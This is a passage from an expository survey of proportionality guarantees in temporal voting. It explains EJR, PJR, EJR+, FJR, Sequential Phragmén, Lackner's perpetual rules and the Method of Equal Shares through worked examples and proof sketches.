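Ten such loners are 10% of the electorate, but they have no joint claim because they never approve a common alternative. Over 100 rounds, each loner deserves one decision. Ten voters with identical ballots would jointly deserve ten decisions, and each would approve all ten. Both groups get ten decisions in total, but the like-minded voters get ten times as much satisfaction. Over 50 rounds, the like-minded voters would deserve five decisions and the loners none.

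One can object that this leaves scattered minorities unprotected, because the definitions reward agreement rather than the merit of a claim. People with unusual needs often differ from one another as much as from the majority, and it seems unfair for them to lose everything because they are unlike each other.

If all 100 voters want different things, each round satisfies one person, so in 50 rounds at least half the voters get nothing under any rule. Teh makes the same point for any series with fewer rounds than voters. With $n$ voters and $T$ rounds, a guarantee to loners that holds whatever the other voters want therefore can't exceed $\lfloor T/n \rfloor$ rounds each. Maximin can give loners more when the other voters agree with one another, but those voters then get less.

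That answer explains why nobody can promise the loners a decision in 50 rounds, but it doesn't show that they should get none. If the other 90 voters always agree, they deserve 45 of the 50 rounds, and nobody has a claim to the last five. Those rounds can go to five of the loners without violating EJR. Loners can also gain a joint claim by finding things they all accept. If all ten agree in 20 of 100 rounds, they deserve two decisions as a group, though each already deserves one alone.

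### Guarantees for individuals

Several researchers have proposed protecting each voter directly, regardless of who agrees with her. Lackner, for example, limits how long a voter can go without a decision she approves. EJR ignores timing. Over 200 rounds, a voter who agrees with none of the other 99 deserves two decisions, and EJR allows these to come in rounds 1 and 200. Even an online rule that gives her what EJR requires after every round could leave her waiting 198 rounds in between. But with $n$ voters, the limit cannot in general be shorter than $n$ rounds, because if everyone wants something different, it takes $n$ rounds to satisfy each voter once.

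Lackner also considered giving each voter a quota based on how many others agree with her. For yes/no decisions, *Beyond Proportional Individual Guarantees for Binary Perpetual Voting* (Gafni and Golan, 2024) describes this quota as the number of decisions that would go her way on average if a randomly chosen voter decided everything. No rule can guarantee every voter this quota, even approximately. Suppose four voters face two yes/no questions, and each holds a different one of the four possible pairs of opinions. Each voter's quota is one decision, but whatever the group decides, one voter wanted the opposite on both questions and gets nothing.

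Conitzer and colleagues relax their $1/n$ requirement by one decision, so that a voter must reach her share if the group changes at most one decision in her favour. With approval ballots, PJR already ensures this. A voter who approves something in $k$ rounds has an exact share of $k/n$, and PJR gives her at least that share rounded down, so she is less than one decision short. The relaxed requirement is more useful when decisions differ in importance, which PJR doesn't take into account.

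Gafni and Golan propose a more generous individual guarantee for yes/no decisions, based on a thought experiment. A voter divides all the decisions into $n$ bundles. An opponent then assigns one bundle to each voter, including her, and each person decides their own bundle as they like. Her maximin share is the number of decisions that go her way if she divides the decisions as well as possible and the opponent assigns the bundles as badly as possible for her:

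$$\mathrm{MMS}_i = \max_{X_1,\dots,X_n} \; \min_{\sigma} \; \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_i(\sigma(j), X_j).$$

Here $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are the bundles, $\sigma(j)$ is the voter who decides bundle $j$, and $a_i(v, X)$ is the number of decisions in $X$ on which voters $i$ and $v$ agree. Despite its name, this share gives a lone dissenter much less than the maximin rule does. If she disagrees with everyone on all $T$ decisions, she gets the outcomes she wants only in her own bundle, so her share is $\lfloor T/n \rfloor$. She does better if she sometimes agrees with others, because their bundles then include outcomes she wants.

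In Gafni and Golan's example, three voters face nine questions. Voter 2 says yes to all nine, voter 1 says yes only to the first six, and voter 3 disagrees with voter 1 on every question. Voter 3 can divide the questions into three bundles, one for each voter to decide, with two of the first six questions and one of the last three in each. She then wins all three decisions in her own bundle, one in voter 2's and none in voter 1's, so her share is four. The shares of voters 1 and 2 are five and six. The group can give everyone their share by siding with the majority on four of the first six questions and two of the last three.

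EJR guarantees each of the three voters three decisions, and requires that voter 1 or voter 2 gets at least four. Gafni and Golan give six instead of four, because they use a version of EJR in which a group's share doesn't shrink when its members disagree in some rounds.

They give an online method that guarantees every voter's maximin share with three voters, and an offline method for four. With seven or more voters, they prove that no online method can guarantee it. Their proof begins with a series of questions on which one voter is always in the minority. The group has to side with her once to give her the one decision she deserves, and the later questions depend on when it does so. The maximin share is therefore an attractive standard for a very small committee, but a committee of seven or more that decides week by week can't promise to meet it.

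### Why groups cannot claim more

Under PJR and EJR, a group's claim shrinks if its members agree in fewer rounds. A more generous definition would let any group claim its share of all $T$ rounds, as long as it agrees in at least as many rounds as it claims. This is closer to the original definitions for committee elections, but it can't always be met in a series of decisions.

Phillips and colleagues show why with 12 voters and six rounds. In round one, voters 1–4 want $x$, voters 5–8 want $y$ and voters 9–12 want $z$. In the other five rounds, all 12 want different things. Any two voters are a sixth of the electorate, so under the generous definition two voters who agree in round one can claim one of the six decisions. Suppose the group chooses $x$. The last five rounds can satisfy at most five of the other eight voters. At least two of the remaining three wanted the same thing in round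 one, and neither gets anything. Choosing $y$ or $z$ leads to the same problem. Under PJR, two voters who agree in one round deserve 1 × 2/12 of a decision, which rounds down to zero.

The generous share can't always be guaranteed, because many groups may agree only in the same few rounds. Committee elections avoid this problem because all their seats are interchangeable. Chandak and colleagues prove that even a fixed fraction of the generous share can't always be guaranteed, however small the fraction. If every round has just two alternatives, though, it is always possible to meet the PJR version of the generous definition.

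Another way to strengthen the guarantee is to keep the formula but apply it to slightly smaller groups. Chandak and colleagues consider lowering the required size from $\ell \cdot n/k$ to $(\ell - \varepsilon) \cdot n/k$. They prove in Theorem 5.1 that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, some elections have no outcome that meets this stronger condition.

A case with 400 voters, 40 rounds and $\varepsilon = 1/2$ shows how the proof works. Each of the first four rounds has a separate alternative for every possible set of 50 voters, approved by exactly those 50. In the other 36 rounds, every voter wants something different. The first four decisions satisfy at most 4 × 50 = 200 voters and the rest at most 36, so at least 164 voters get nothing. Any 50 of these voters agreed in the first four rounds. PJR does not entitle such a group to a decision, because a group that agrees in four rounds needs 400/4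 = 100 members to deserve one. Halving the threshold to 50 would entitle every such group to a decision, which no outcome can provide.

Such an election is highly artificial, so a group might settle for a rule that meets the stronger condition whenever the ballots allow it. Theorem 5.2 of Chandak and colleagues shows that no online or semi-online rule can do this. Suppose the rule has decided the first 39 rounds of the example. In the last round, 51 people who have got nothing so far want 51 different things, and the other 349 agree on one alternative, $c$. Whatever the group chooses, at least 50 of the 51 end up with nothing. It could have avoided this by satisfying 50 of those 51 in round one and choosing $c$ at the end, but in round one it couldn't know which 50.

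The size requirement can still be slightly lower. Phillips and colleagues compare EJR with a guarantee by Tomáš Masařík and colleagues, which gives $\ell$ rounds to any group of more than $\ell \cdot n/(k+1)$ voters who agree in $k$ rounds. If there is only one decision, two voters out of three who agree on it then deserve to win it, as one would expect. With 400 voters and four rounds of agreement, a group needs 81 members instead of 100 to deserve one decision. An offline rule can always meet this guarantee. For groups that claim one decision, this threshold is about as low as possible, because the construction behind Theorem 5.1 rules out lower ones when the electorate is large enough.

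### Checking whether an outcome is fair

A group that negotiates its decisions may want to check afterwards whether those decisions meet EJR. This is easy for one set of voters. The group counts the rounds in which those voters agree, works out how many decisions they deserve, and sees whether at least one of them got that many. But 100 voters form about $10^{30}$ sets, which is too many to check one by one.

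Chandak and colleagues report that Edith Elkind and colleagues proved in 2025 that checking an outcome is coNP-complete for JR, PJR, EJR and their weak forms, except Weak JR with two alternatives per round. Anyone who finds a neglected group can quickly prove the violation, but no known method quickly confirms, for every large election, that no such group exists. This is a reason to adopt a rule whose outcomes provably meet the guarantee, so that nobody has to check each one.

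Phillips and colleagues found another way around the problem, a guarantee called EJR+ that is stronger than EJR but much easier to check. EJR counts only the rounds in which everybody in a group agrees, while EJR+ also counts rounds in which many of them do. Suppose there are $\tau$ rounds in each of which at least $\sigma$ members of a group approve a common alternative, not necessarily the same members each time. EJR+ then requires that either some member has a satisfaction of at least $\lfloor \tau\sigma/n \rfloor$, or all members approve the decision in every round where the whole group agrees.

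For example, suppose six voters make 13 decisions. Three of them, Ana, Ben and Cleo, all agree in round one. In each of the other 12 rounds, two of them agree and the third wants something else, with each pair agreeing four times. Under EJR, each of the three deserves two decisions individually, and forming a pair or a trio doesn't entitle them to more. At least two of the three agree in every round, so EJR+ requires that one of them get at least $\lfloor 13 \times 2/6 \rfloor = 4$ decisions they agree with, unless the decision in round one is the one all three want.

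To check EJR+, one takes each combination of round, losing alternative and satisfaction level, and collects everyone who approved that alternative in that round but is below that level. The outcome fails if these people agree often enough to deserve that level and at least one of them didn't approve that round's decision. Smaller groups don't need to be checked, because adding people to a group never reduces the agreement that EJR+ counts. With 100 rounds and five alternatives in each, this takes at most 50,000 checks. An outcome that passes also meets EJR, but one that fails might still meet it.

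### Credit for compromise

Full Justified Representation (FJR), also from Phillips and colleagues, drops the requirement that a group ever agrees unanimously. A group $S$ nominates a set of rounds $Q$, and an imagined opponent picks the group's proportional part of them, choosing the rounds that suit it least. The group then works out how satisfied it could make its least satisfied member by deciding those rounds itself:

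$$\mu_S(Q) = \min_{\substack{R \subseteq Q \\ |R| = \lfloor |Q| \cdot |S|/n \rfloor}} \; \max_{\text{decisions in } R} \; \min_{i \in S} \; (\text{satisfaction of } i \text{ in } R).$$

FJR takes the highest value that any $Q$ gives and requires at least one member to be satisfied at least that many times in the actual outcome. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo nominate the 12 rounds in which only two of them agree. They are half the electorate, so they get six of those rounds. The opponent might pick all four in which Ana and Ben agree and two in which Ben and Cleo agree. The three can still decide these rounds so that each is satisfied three times, and no other choice of six rounds leaves them worse off. FJR therefore requires at least one of them to be satisfied three times, compared with two under EJR.

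Phillips and colleagues prove that every election has an outcome that meets EJR+ and one that meets FJR. They can find an EJR+ outcome quickly, but their method for FJR is slow, and nobody knows whether a fast one exists. Teh chose to study EJR+ partly for this reason.

Core stability is stronger than FJR. It rules out any outcome where a group could make all its members better off by using its proportional share of some set of rounds, even if the opponent picks which of those rounds the group gets. Phillips and colleagues leave open whether every election has a core-stable outcome.

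## Deciding one round at a time with Phragmén's rule

Sequential Phragmén guarantees PJR without using any information about later rounds. Under PJR, if a large enough group of voters agree, at least one of them approves the decision in as many rounds as the group deserves. Martin Lackner and Jan Maly adapted Sequential Phragmén from Phragmén's 1894 election method. Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, call it Perpetual Phragmén and describe it as the only known online rule that satisfies PJR.

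### How the rule works

Every decision creates a load of 1, which the rule divides among voters who approve that decision. A voter's load $x^i$ starts at 0 and never falls. It records how much of the cost of past decisions she has borne. In each round, the rule works out how high loads would have to rise if the group chose alternative $c$:

$$s_c = \min_{S \subseteq \{i \,:\, c \in A_j^i\}} \frac{1 + \sum_{i \in S} x^i}{|S|}.$$

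$S$ can be any non-empty set of $c$'s supporters. The fraction is the load each voter in $S$ would have if they pooled their existing loads, added the new load of 1, and split the total equally.

Chandak and colleagues illustrate the formula by drawing each supporter's load as a bar, with the bars side by side, and pouring one unit of water on top. The water fills the space above the shortest bars first, and $s_c$ is the level at which it settles. Bars taller than $s_c$ stay dry.

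Suppose $c$ has four supporters, with loads of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the two with the lowest loads share the new load, each ends up with 1.1/2 = 0.55. If the lowest three share it, each ends up with 1.3/3 ≈ 0.43, and if all four do, each ends up with 2.2/4 = 0.55. So $s_c$ is 0.43, and if $c$ wins, the first three voters each end up with that load. The fourth keeps her load of 0.9, even though she approves the decision.

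A group can run each round by hand or in a spreadsheet:

1. For each alternative, sort its supporters from lowest load to highest. Compute the fraction for the lowest one, the lowest two, and so on. The smallest result is $s_c$.
2. Choose the alternative with the lowest $s_c$, breaking ties in any way.
3. Raise the load of every supporter under the water to $s_c$, and leave all other loads as they are.

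The dry bars matter because the available alternatives can change from round to round. In a committee election with a fixed list of candidates, no supporter of a candidate can have a load above that candidate's water level, because the rule would otherwise have elected the candidate earlier. In a series of decisions, an alternative may not have existed earlier, so some of its supporters may already have loads above its water level.

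### The 66, the 33 and the lone voter

In the electorate where maximin and leximin gave poor results, 66 voters approve only $a$, 33 approve only $b$ and one approves only $c$. Voters who approve the same option always have the same load, so the calculation is short. The table shows the first four rounds, with loads in 66ths.

| Round | $s_a$ | $s_b$ | $s_c$ | Decision | Load of each $a$ voter afterwards | Load of each $b$ voter afterwards |
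|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/66 | 2/66 | 66/66 | $a$ | 1/66 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/66 | 2/66 | 66/66 | $a$ (tied with $b$) | 2/66 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/66 | 2/66 | 66/66 | $b$ | 2/66 | 2/66 |
| 4 | 3/66 | 4/66 | 66/66 | $a$ | 3/66 | 2/66 |

If the group breaks the tie in round two the other way, it chooses $a, b, a, a$ instead of $a, a, b, a$. Either way, $a$ wins three of the four rounds and $b$ wins one.

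Each further win for $a$ adds 1/66 to the load of each of its supporters, and each win for $b$ adds 1/33. The lone voter has nobody to share with, so $s_c$ is 1 until she wins. The other two camps win the first 97 rounds, 65 for $a$ and 32 for $b$, after which one more win would bring either camp's load to 1. All three alternatives therefore tie at 1 in round 98, and rounds 98 to 100 go to $a$, $b$ and $c$ in an order that depends on the tie-breaking. After 100 rounds the totals are 66, 33 and 1, every voter has a load of 1, and the pattern repeats.

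So the lone voter gets her way about once every 100 rounds. Losing doesn't lower her $s_c$, which is still 1 after 90 losses. She wins because the loads of the other 99 voters rise to that level. This is the main difference from a rule that favors whoever has lost most often.

The same thing happens in the electorate with 90 like-minded voters and ten loners. The 90 win all of the first 11 rounds, whereas maximin gave ten of those rounds to the loners. Each loner gets one decision between rounds 90 and 100.

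### When alliances change

Phragmén's rule doesn't require information about who belongs to which camp, so it keeps working when camps break up. This happens in the group of five friends, where three always want the cinema and the other two agree on the amusement park only for the first three weeks.

In week one, the cinema wins because it would give each of its supporters a load of 1/3, while the amusement park would give each of its supporters 1/2. In week two, another cinema trip would raise its supporters' loads to 2/3, so the park wins with 1/2. The cinema wins week three with 2/3 against 1. From week four on, the pair no longer agree, and each already has a load of 1/2, so an outing for one of them alone would raise her load to 3/2. The cinema wins weeks four and five because it raises its supporters' loads only to 1 and then 4/3. The pair make up 2/5 of the group and agreed for three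 weeks, so they deserved 3 × 2/5 of a decision, or one after rounding down, which they got in week two.

They might not have been so lucky in a larger group. Chandak and colleagues give an example with seven voters and seven rounds. Five voters always want $b$. The other two both want $a$ in rounds one and two, and after that one wants $c$ and the other $d$. In the first two rounds $s_a$ is 1/2, while $s_b$ is only 1/5 and then 2/5, so $b$ wins both. Over the whole series $b$ wins five times, and $c$ and $d$ once each. Choosing $a$ in the first two rounds and $b$ in the other five would have been better, because the five would still have had five satisfied rounds each, and the pair would have had two each instead of one.

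This wasteful outcome doesn't violate PJR, because two voters out of seven who agree in two rounds deserve less than one decision.

### Why the rule satisfies PJR

Chandak and colleagues prove that Sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR by assuming that it has neglected a group and showing that this leads to a contradiction in the loads. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 voters agree in 40 rounds and so deserve 12 decisions. Suppose that members of this group approved at most 11 decisions in the whole series.

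First, the 30 voters' combined load is at most 11, because each decision creates a load of 1 and the group bears none of it unless a member approves the decision.

Second, all 30 approved some alternative in common in each of the 40 rounds. Sharing its load among them would have brought each of them to a load of at most (11 + 1)/30 = 0.4. The rule chooses the alternative with the lowest level, so its choice in each of those rounds also had a level of at most 0.4.

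Third, at least 40 − 11 = 29 of those rounds went to alternatives that no member of the group approved, so the other 70 voters carried the entire load from those rounds, at least 29 in total.

But the 70 outsiders can't have carried all 29 units of load that these rounds created. A voter who takes on load in a round ends that round at the water level, which was at most 0.4 in all of these rounds. Loads never fall, so each outsider took on at most 0.4 over the 29 rounds, and all 70 together took on at most 70 × 0.4 = 28. The rule therefore can't have neglected the group.

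In general, if a group $S$ agrees in $k$ rounds, deserves $\ell$ decisions and gets fewer, the most that outsiders can carry in the rounds that went against it is

$$(n - |S|) \cdot \frac{\ell}{|S|} = \frac{n\ell}{|S|} - \ell \le k - \ell,$$

because a group that deserves $\ell$ decisions has at least $\ell n/k$ members. The rounds that went against it created a load of at least $k - \ell + 1$, which is too much by 1.

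The proof holds for any tie-breaking method, so a committee can, for example, toss a coin or let the chair choose.

Choosing the lowest level in every round is essential. Lackner and Maly describe a looser condition, perpetual priceability, in terms of money. Each decision costs 1, only voters who approve it pay, and everyone has the same budget. The group raises the budgets only until some alternative's supporters can afford it. Chandak and colleagues show that this condition guarantees Weak PJR but not PJR.

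In their example, six voters make four decisions. All six want different things in round one, and voter 1 gets her way. In the next three rounds, voters 1–3 want $g$ and voters 4–6 want $h$. Voter 1 pays the full price of 1 for the first decision, so everyone must have a budget of 1. Voters 4–6 can then buy $h$ in all three remaining rounds by each paying 1/3 per round. The condition allows this outcome, although voters 2 and 3 have spent nothing and deserve 3 × 2/6 = 1 decision because they agree in three rounds.

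Phragmén's rule chooses $h$ in round two and then $g$, because voters 2 and 3 can carry $g$ with loads of 1/2 each, while a second $h$ would bring its supporters' loads to 2/3. Voter 1 also approves $g$, but her load is already 1, so she takes on none of the load for $g$, and her early win does not count against voters 2 and 3.

### A group of six that gets five decisions

Weak EJR requires that in every group that always agrees, at least one member approves as many decisions as the group deserves. Chandak and colleagues prove that Phragmén's rule does not guarantee this, using an example in which each of ten voters submits the same ballot in all ten rounds.

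| Voters | Approve in every round |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | $a, b$ |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | $a, c$ |
| 8, 9 | $b, c$ |
| 10 | $b$ |

Voters 4–9 all approve $c$. They are six of the ten voters and agree in all ten rounds, so one of them should approve at least six decisions. The rule instead alternates between $a$ and $b$ and never chooses $c$. Voters 4–7 approve $a$ and voters 8 and 9 approve $b$, so each of the six approves five decisions. Voters 1–3 approve all ten.

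Alternative $a$ wins round one because it has seven supporters and the other two have six each. In round two, $b$ wins with a level of 0.238, against 0.262 for $c$. The level for $c$ is higher because four of its supporters helped $a$ win round one, compared with three of $b$'s. In round three, $a$ beats $c$ by 0.327 to 0.341. $c$ keeps losing narrowly because some of its supporters have always just helped another alternative win.

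After ten rounds, the loads are nearly equal, at about 0.92 for each of voters 4–7 and 1.05 for each of the other six, so the load is divided fairly. But voters 1–3 got ten decisions they approved of and the rest got five, because the rule tracks voters' loads and not how often they are satisfied. PJR does not rule this out, since every decision was approved by at least one of the six.

The shortfall is only one round. Replacing one $a$ with $c$ would fix it, because voters 8 and 9 would then each approve six decisions. A committee could reasonably accept this result, but the example doesn't show that shortfalls are always this small.

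### Can any online rule do better?

Nobody knows whether an online rule can satisfy Weak EJR, a question Borodin and Lueger still listed as open in March 2026. The problem is easier when the alternatives and ballots stay the same every round. Chandak and colleagues point to a known online method that satisfies EJR in that case, although Phragmén's rule fails even Weak EJR there.

In the general case, finding such a rule would settle an old question about committee elections. It is a major open problem whether any committee rule satisfies both the original version of EJR and committee monotonicity, which means that no member is removed when the committee grows by one seat. A hiring panel needs committee monotonicity if it may later get the money for one more post, since it can't take back the offers it has already made.

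Chandak and colleagues show how to build one from an online rule that satisfies Weak EJR. They run the rule on a series of votes with the same candidates and the same approval ballots, removing each winner before the next round. The first $k$ winners form the committee of size $k$. Adding a seat means holding one more round, so nobody already elected loses a seat.

For EJR, consider a group large enough to deserve $\ell$ of the $k$ seats, whose members have at least $\ell$ candidates in common. Suppose no member approves $\ell$ of the winners. Then at least one of their common candidates didn't win and was therefore on the list in all $k$ rounds. This means the group agreed in every round, so by Weak EJR some member approves at least $\ell$ winners, which contradicts the assumption.

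The construction needs an online rule because the guarantee has to hold for every committee size at once. A rule that is given the number of rounds in advance can be tailored to one size, but it may then choose different people for the next size up. A proof that no online rule satisfies Weak EJR would leave the committee question open. Chandak and colleagues suggest that such a negative result may be easier to find for series of decisions than for committees.

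Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025) prove in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* that no rule can guarantee full EJR without seeing future ballots. This also applies to semi-online rules, which are given the number of rounds in advance.

One of their own offline methods for finding EJR outcomes shows what foresight contributes. It begins with the group that deserves the most decisions, sets aside every group that shares a member with it, and repeats this with the groups that are left. Each selected group then chooses decisions that all its members approve, starting with the group that agrees in the fewest rounds. The selected groups have no members in common, so their claims fit into the available rounds and every member gets their group's full number of decisions. Each group set aside shares a member with a selected group whose claim was at least as large, so it too has one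 sufficiently satisfied member.

Both steps depend on the future. A group that has agreed twice so far may agree 20 more times or never again, so an online rule can't tell which claims will turn out to be the largest or which group is about to run out of chances. This matters less under PJR, which doesn't need the same person to benefit repeatedly. Under EJR, the rule has to start favouring somebody before it knows which groups she will belong to. (The offline method has its own drawback, which is that it examines every possible group and so becomes impractical with more than a few dozen voters.)

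### Two earlier online rules

In 2020, Lackner proposed two other online rules intended to produce proportional outcomes. Both give every voter a weight and choose the alternative whose supporters have the highest combined weight.

Perpetual Quota builds on support, Lackner's measure of how widely others share a voter's approvals. Adding up a voter's support over all rounds so far gives her quota, and her weight is the amount by which her satisfaction falls short of it:

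$$w_i = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{t=1}^{j} \mathrm{supp}_t(i) - U^i_{j-1}\Big),$$

where $U^i_{j-1}$ is the number of earlier decisions she approved. With 66, 33 and one voter, the quotas grow by 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01 per round, and the rule divides 100 rounds in exactly the right proportions.

When ballots overlap, there may be no outcome that meets every voter's quota. Suppose that of ten voters, one approves only $x$, one approves only $y$, one approves only $z$, and seven approve both $x$ and $y$. Eight voters support $x$ and eight support $y$, so the quota of every voter except the $z$ supporter grows by 0.8 per round. The group can't choose $x$ in 80% of the rounds and $y$ in 80% as well. It alternates between them, and the two voters who approve only $x$ or only $y$ fall further behind their quotas.

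By round ten, the voter who wants only $y$ has a quota of 8 and a satisfaction of 4, so her weight is 4. The voter who wants $z$ has a weight of 1. The gap keeps widening, so $z$ never wins. After 1,000 rounds, the voter who wants $z$ deserves 100 decisions and has none. Perpetual Quota thus has the opposite fault to maximin, because it gives a contrarian voter nothing. Phragmén's rule satisfies PJR, which guarantees this voter one decision in the first ten rounds.

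Perpetual Consensus is closer to Phragmén's rule, but it charges supporters equally whether or not they have already paid a lot. Every voter starts with a weight of 1, and only voters with positive weights count. Let $S_+$ be the set of those who approve the winning alternative. After the decision, the weights change as follows:

$$w_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} w_i + 1 - \dfrac{n}{|S_+|} & \text{if } i \in S_+, \\[2mm] w_i + 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

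Every voter gains 1 unit of weight per round, and the supporters of the winning option together lose $n$, the number of voters, so the total weight never changes. In the electorate of 66, 33 and one, this rule also gives each group the correct number of decisions after 100 rounds. The lone voter gets her decision much sooner than under Phragmén's rule, in round 40 or 43 depending on how a tie is broken, because each loss adds 1 to her weight.

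Weight that builds up this way can also work against a minority. Suppose 100 voters all want different things for 20 rounds. Each winner loses 100 in weight and drops far below zero, so 20 different people win. From round 21 on, 60 of the remaining voters agree on one alternative and the other 20 agree on another. All 80 have a weight of 21 by then, so the larger group has a combined weight of 1,260 and the smaller group 420. The larger group's weight falls by 40 each round it wins, while the smaller group's rises by 20, so the smaller group takes 14 rounds to catch up.

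The 20 voters agreed in all 14 of those rounds, so they deserve 14 × 20/100 = 2.8 decisions, or two after rounding down, but they get none. Phragmén's rule would have given them three. It starts both groups with a load of zero in round 21, because neither has received anything yet, and then divides the decisions three to one.

Chandak and colleagues report that both of Lackner's rules fail PJR, EJR and their weak forms. The rules even fail a less demanding condition that protects only groups whose members submit identical ballots and share no approvals with outsiders. An online version of Thiele's method, which gives a voter with $k$ satisfied rounds a weight of $1/(k+1)$, fails Weak PJR too.

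## Using advance knowledge: equal budgets and Proportional Approval Voting

Under Phragmén's rule, a group whose members always agree can end up with no member as satisfied as Weak EJR requires. Voters who know how many decisions they will make can avoid this with the Method of Equal Shares (MES). If they also have all the ballots before making the first decision, they can satisfy full EJR with Proportional Approval Voting (PAV).

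### Equal budgets

Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron proposed MES for committee elections in 2020. It has since found practical use in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. Chandak and colleagues adapted it to a series of decisions. Every voter $i$ starts with a budget $b_i = 1$, and each decision costs $p = n/T$, so the voters together have exactly enough for all $T$ decisions. Only voters who approve a decision pay for it. An alternative $c$ is $\rho$-affordable if its supporters can raise the price without any of them paying more than $\rho$:

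$$\sum_{i \,:\, c \in A_j^i} \min(b_i, \rho) \ge p.$$

In each round, MES chooses the alternative that is affordable at the lowest $\rho$. Each supporter then pays $\rho$, or everything she has left if that is less.

With groups of 66, 33 and 1 voters and four rounds, each decision costs 100/4 = 25. The lone voter has a budget of 1, so she can never buy $c$.

| Round | Cost to each supporter of $a$ | Cost to each supporter of $b$ | Decision | Money left to the 66, the 33 and the one |
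|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.76 | $a$ | 41, 33, 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.76 | $a$ | 16, 33, 1 |
| 3 | cannot afford it | 0.76 | $b$ | 16, 8, 1 |
| 4 | cannot afford it | cannot afford it | none | 16, 8, 1 |

In round four the voters still have 25 between them, which is the price of one decision, but no alternative's supporters have that much, so MES stops and another rule has to make the remaining decisions. Chandak and colleagues suggest Sequential Phragmén. The first three decisions gave each of the 66 and each of the 33 a load of 2/66. Another win for $a$ would raise its supporters' loads to 3/66, compared with 4/66 for $b$, so Phragmén's rule adds $a$. Overall, $a$ wins three rounds and $b$ wins one, as under Phragmén's rule alone.

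Over 100 rounds the price is 1 and MES never stops early. The 66 buy $a$ in each of the first 66 rounds, which uses up their money. The 33 then buy $b$ 33 times, and the lone voter spends her whole budget on $c$ in round 100. Everyone gets exactly the right share, but the 33 wait 66 rounds for their first decision, while Phragmén's rule gives them one by round three. The wait is so long because MES ignores how much voters have already spent, as long as they can still pay. If the series ends unexpectedly after 60 rounds, the 33 will have won no decisions. A committee should therefore use MES only if it is sure of the number of rounds.

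### Why groups that always agree get their share

Chandak and colleagues prove that MES satisfies Weak EJR, no matter which rule completes it. Suppose 30 of 100 voters agree in all 40 rounds. The price is 100/40 = 2.5, and the group deserves 12 decisions. Suppose also that no member of the group approves more than 11 decisions.

When MES ends, at least one of the 30 has less than 1/12 of a unit left. Otherwise they would have at least 30/12 = 2.5 between them, enough to buy an alternative they all approve in the round where MES stopped. (If MES made all 40 decisions, nobody has any money left.) This voter spent more than 11/12 on at most 11 decisions, so she paid more than 1/12 for at least one of them.

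Before the first round in which any of the 30 paid more than 1/12, each had paid at most 1/12 for each of at most 11 decisions, so each still had at least 1/12. By paying 1/12 each, they could have bought an alternative they all approve. MES chooses the alternative with the lowest $\rho$, so it wouldn't have chosen one that cost any of them more. This contradiction shows that some member approves at least 12 decisions.

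In the ten-voter example where Phragmén's rule gives each of the six supporters of $c$ five decisions instead of six, MES chooses $a$ seven times and then $b$ three times. Four of the six supporters get seven decisions and the other two get three. This satisfies weak EJR, which requires only one supporter to get six decisions, but the two with three are worse off than under Phragmén's rule.

The proof needs the group to have a common alternative both in the round where a member first pays too much and in the round where MES stops. Nobody knows in advance which rounds these will be, so the proof works only for groups that agree in every round.

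### Groups that agree only early on

Chandak and colleagues show what can happen to other groups with eight voters and 16 rounds.

| Voters | Approve in rounds 1–10 | Approve in rounds 11–16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ | $c$ |
| 2 | $a$ | $d$ |
| 3 | $a$ | $e$ |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | $b$ | $b$ |

Each decision costs 8/16 = 0.5. In round one, $b$ costs its five supporters 1/10 each and $a$ costs its three supporters 1/6 each, so $b$ wins. $b$ wins the next nine rounds in the same way, and its supporters then have no money left. Voters 1–3 still have their entire budgets, but they no longer agree. Each can afford two decisions alone, so $c$, $d$ and $e$ win two rounds each. The three voters agreed in ten rounds and deserve 10 × 3/8 = 3.75 decisions, or three after rounding down. Each approves only two of the winning outcomes, which violates EJR.

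Phragmén's rule is better for every voter here, even though it doesn't use the number of rounds. It chooses $a$ in four of the first ten rounds, $b$ in 11 rounds in total, and one of $c$, $d$ and $e$ in round 16. Two of voters 1–3 have a satisfaction of four and the third has five, while each of the other five voters has 11 instead of ten.

MES can also violate PJR. In another example from the paper, three voters make six decisions. Voter 1 approves $a$ in the first three rounds and nothing after that, while voters 2 and 3 approve $b$ in every round. The price is 0.5, so voters 2 and 3 buy $b$ for 0.25 each in the first four rounds and then run out of money. Voter 1 still has money, but she approves nothing in the remaining rounds. Since $b$ is the only alternative in the last three rounds, no completion rule can give her the one decision she deserves under PJR.

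MES can fail to give a group its fair share even when everyone approves something in every round, as another example from Chandak and colleagues shows. There are 100 voters and ten rounds, so each decision costs 10. In the first seven rounds, 70 voters want $a$ and 30 want $b$. In the last three, the 70 want $c$ and the 30 all want different things. The 70 buy $a$ seven times for 1/7 each and run out of money. The 30 haven't spent anything, but none of them can pay 10 alone, so MES stops. Phragmén's rule would then choose $c$ three times, as would most other completion rules. The 30 deserved 7 × 30/100 = 2.1 decisions, or two after rounding down, but get none.

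Chandak and colleagues leave open whether some choice of the remaining decisions can always restore PJR when there are no empty ballots. Their own example seems to show that it can't, because by round eight no choice of the last three decisions satisfies PJR. Those decisions can please at most three of the 30 voters. The other 27 or more agreed in seven rounds, which entitles them to at least 7 × 27/100 = 1.89 decisions, or one after rounding down, but they get none.

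### When the voters spend all their money

PJR fails only if MES stops early. Theorem 4.7 of Chandak and colleagues shows this with some simple accounting. If MES makes all $T$ decisions, the voters have spent everything they had. A group $S$ has then paid $|S|$ in total. It can't have paid more than $n/T$ for any one decision, so it helped to pay for at least

$$\frac{|S|}{n/T} = T \cdot \frac{|S|}{n}$$

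decisions. Voters pay only for decisions they approve, so some member approves each of these decisions.

This gives every group its share of all $T$ rounds, even if its members never agree, which is more than PJR requires. In the 16-round example, voters 1–3 got six decisions between them, exactly their 3/8 share. But those decisions came after the three had stopped agreeing, so each voter approved only two.

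In some elections no outcome can give every group this much, and MES then has to stop early. This happens in the earlier election with 12 voters and six rounds, where each decision costs 2. A camp of four can buy the first decision, but after that everyone wants something different and nobody can afford a decision alone.

A group can use the accounts as a quick check on the outcome. If nobody has money left after the last purchase, the outcome satisfies PJR. If MES stopped early, PJR may still hold, but only Weak EJR is certain.

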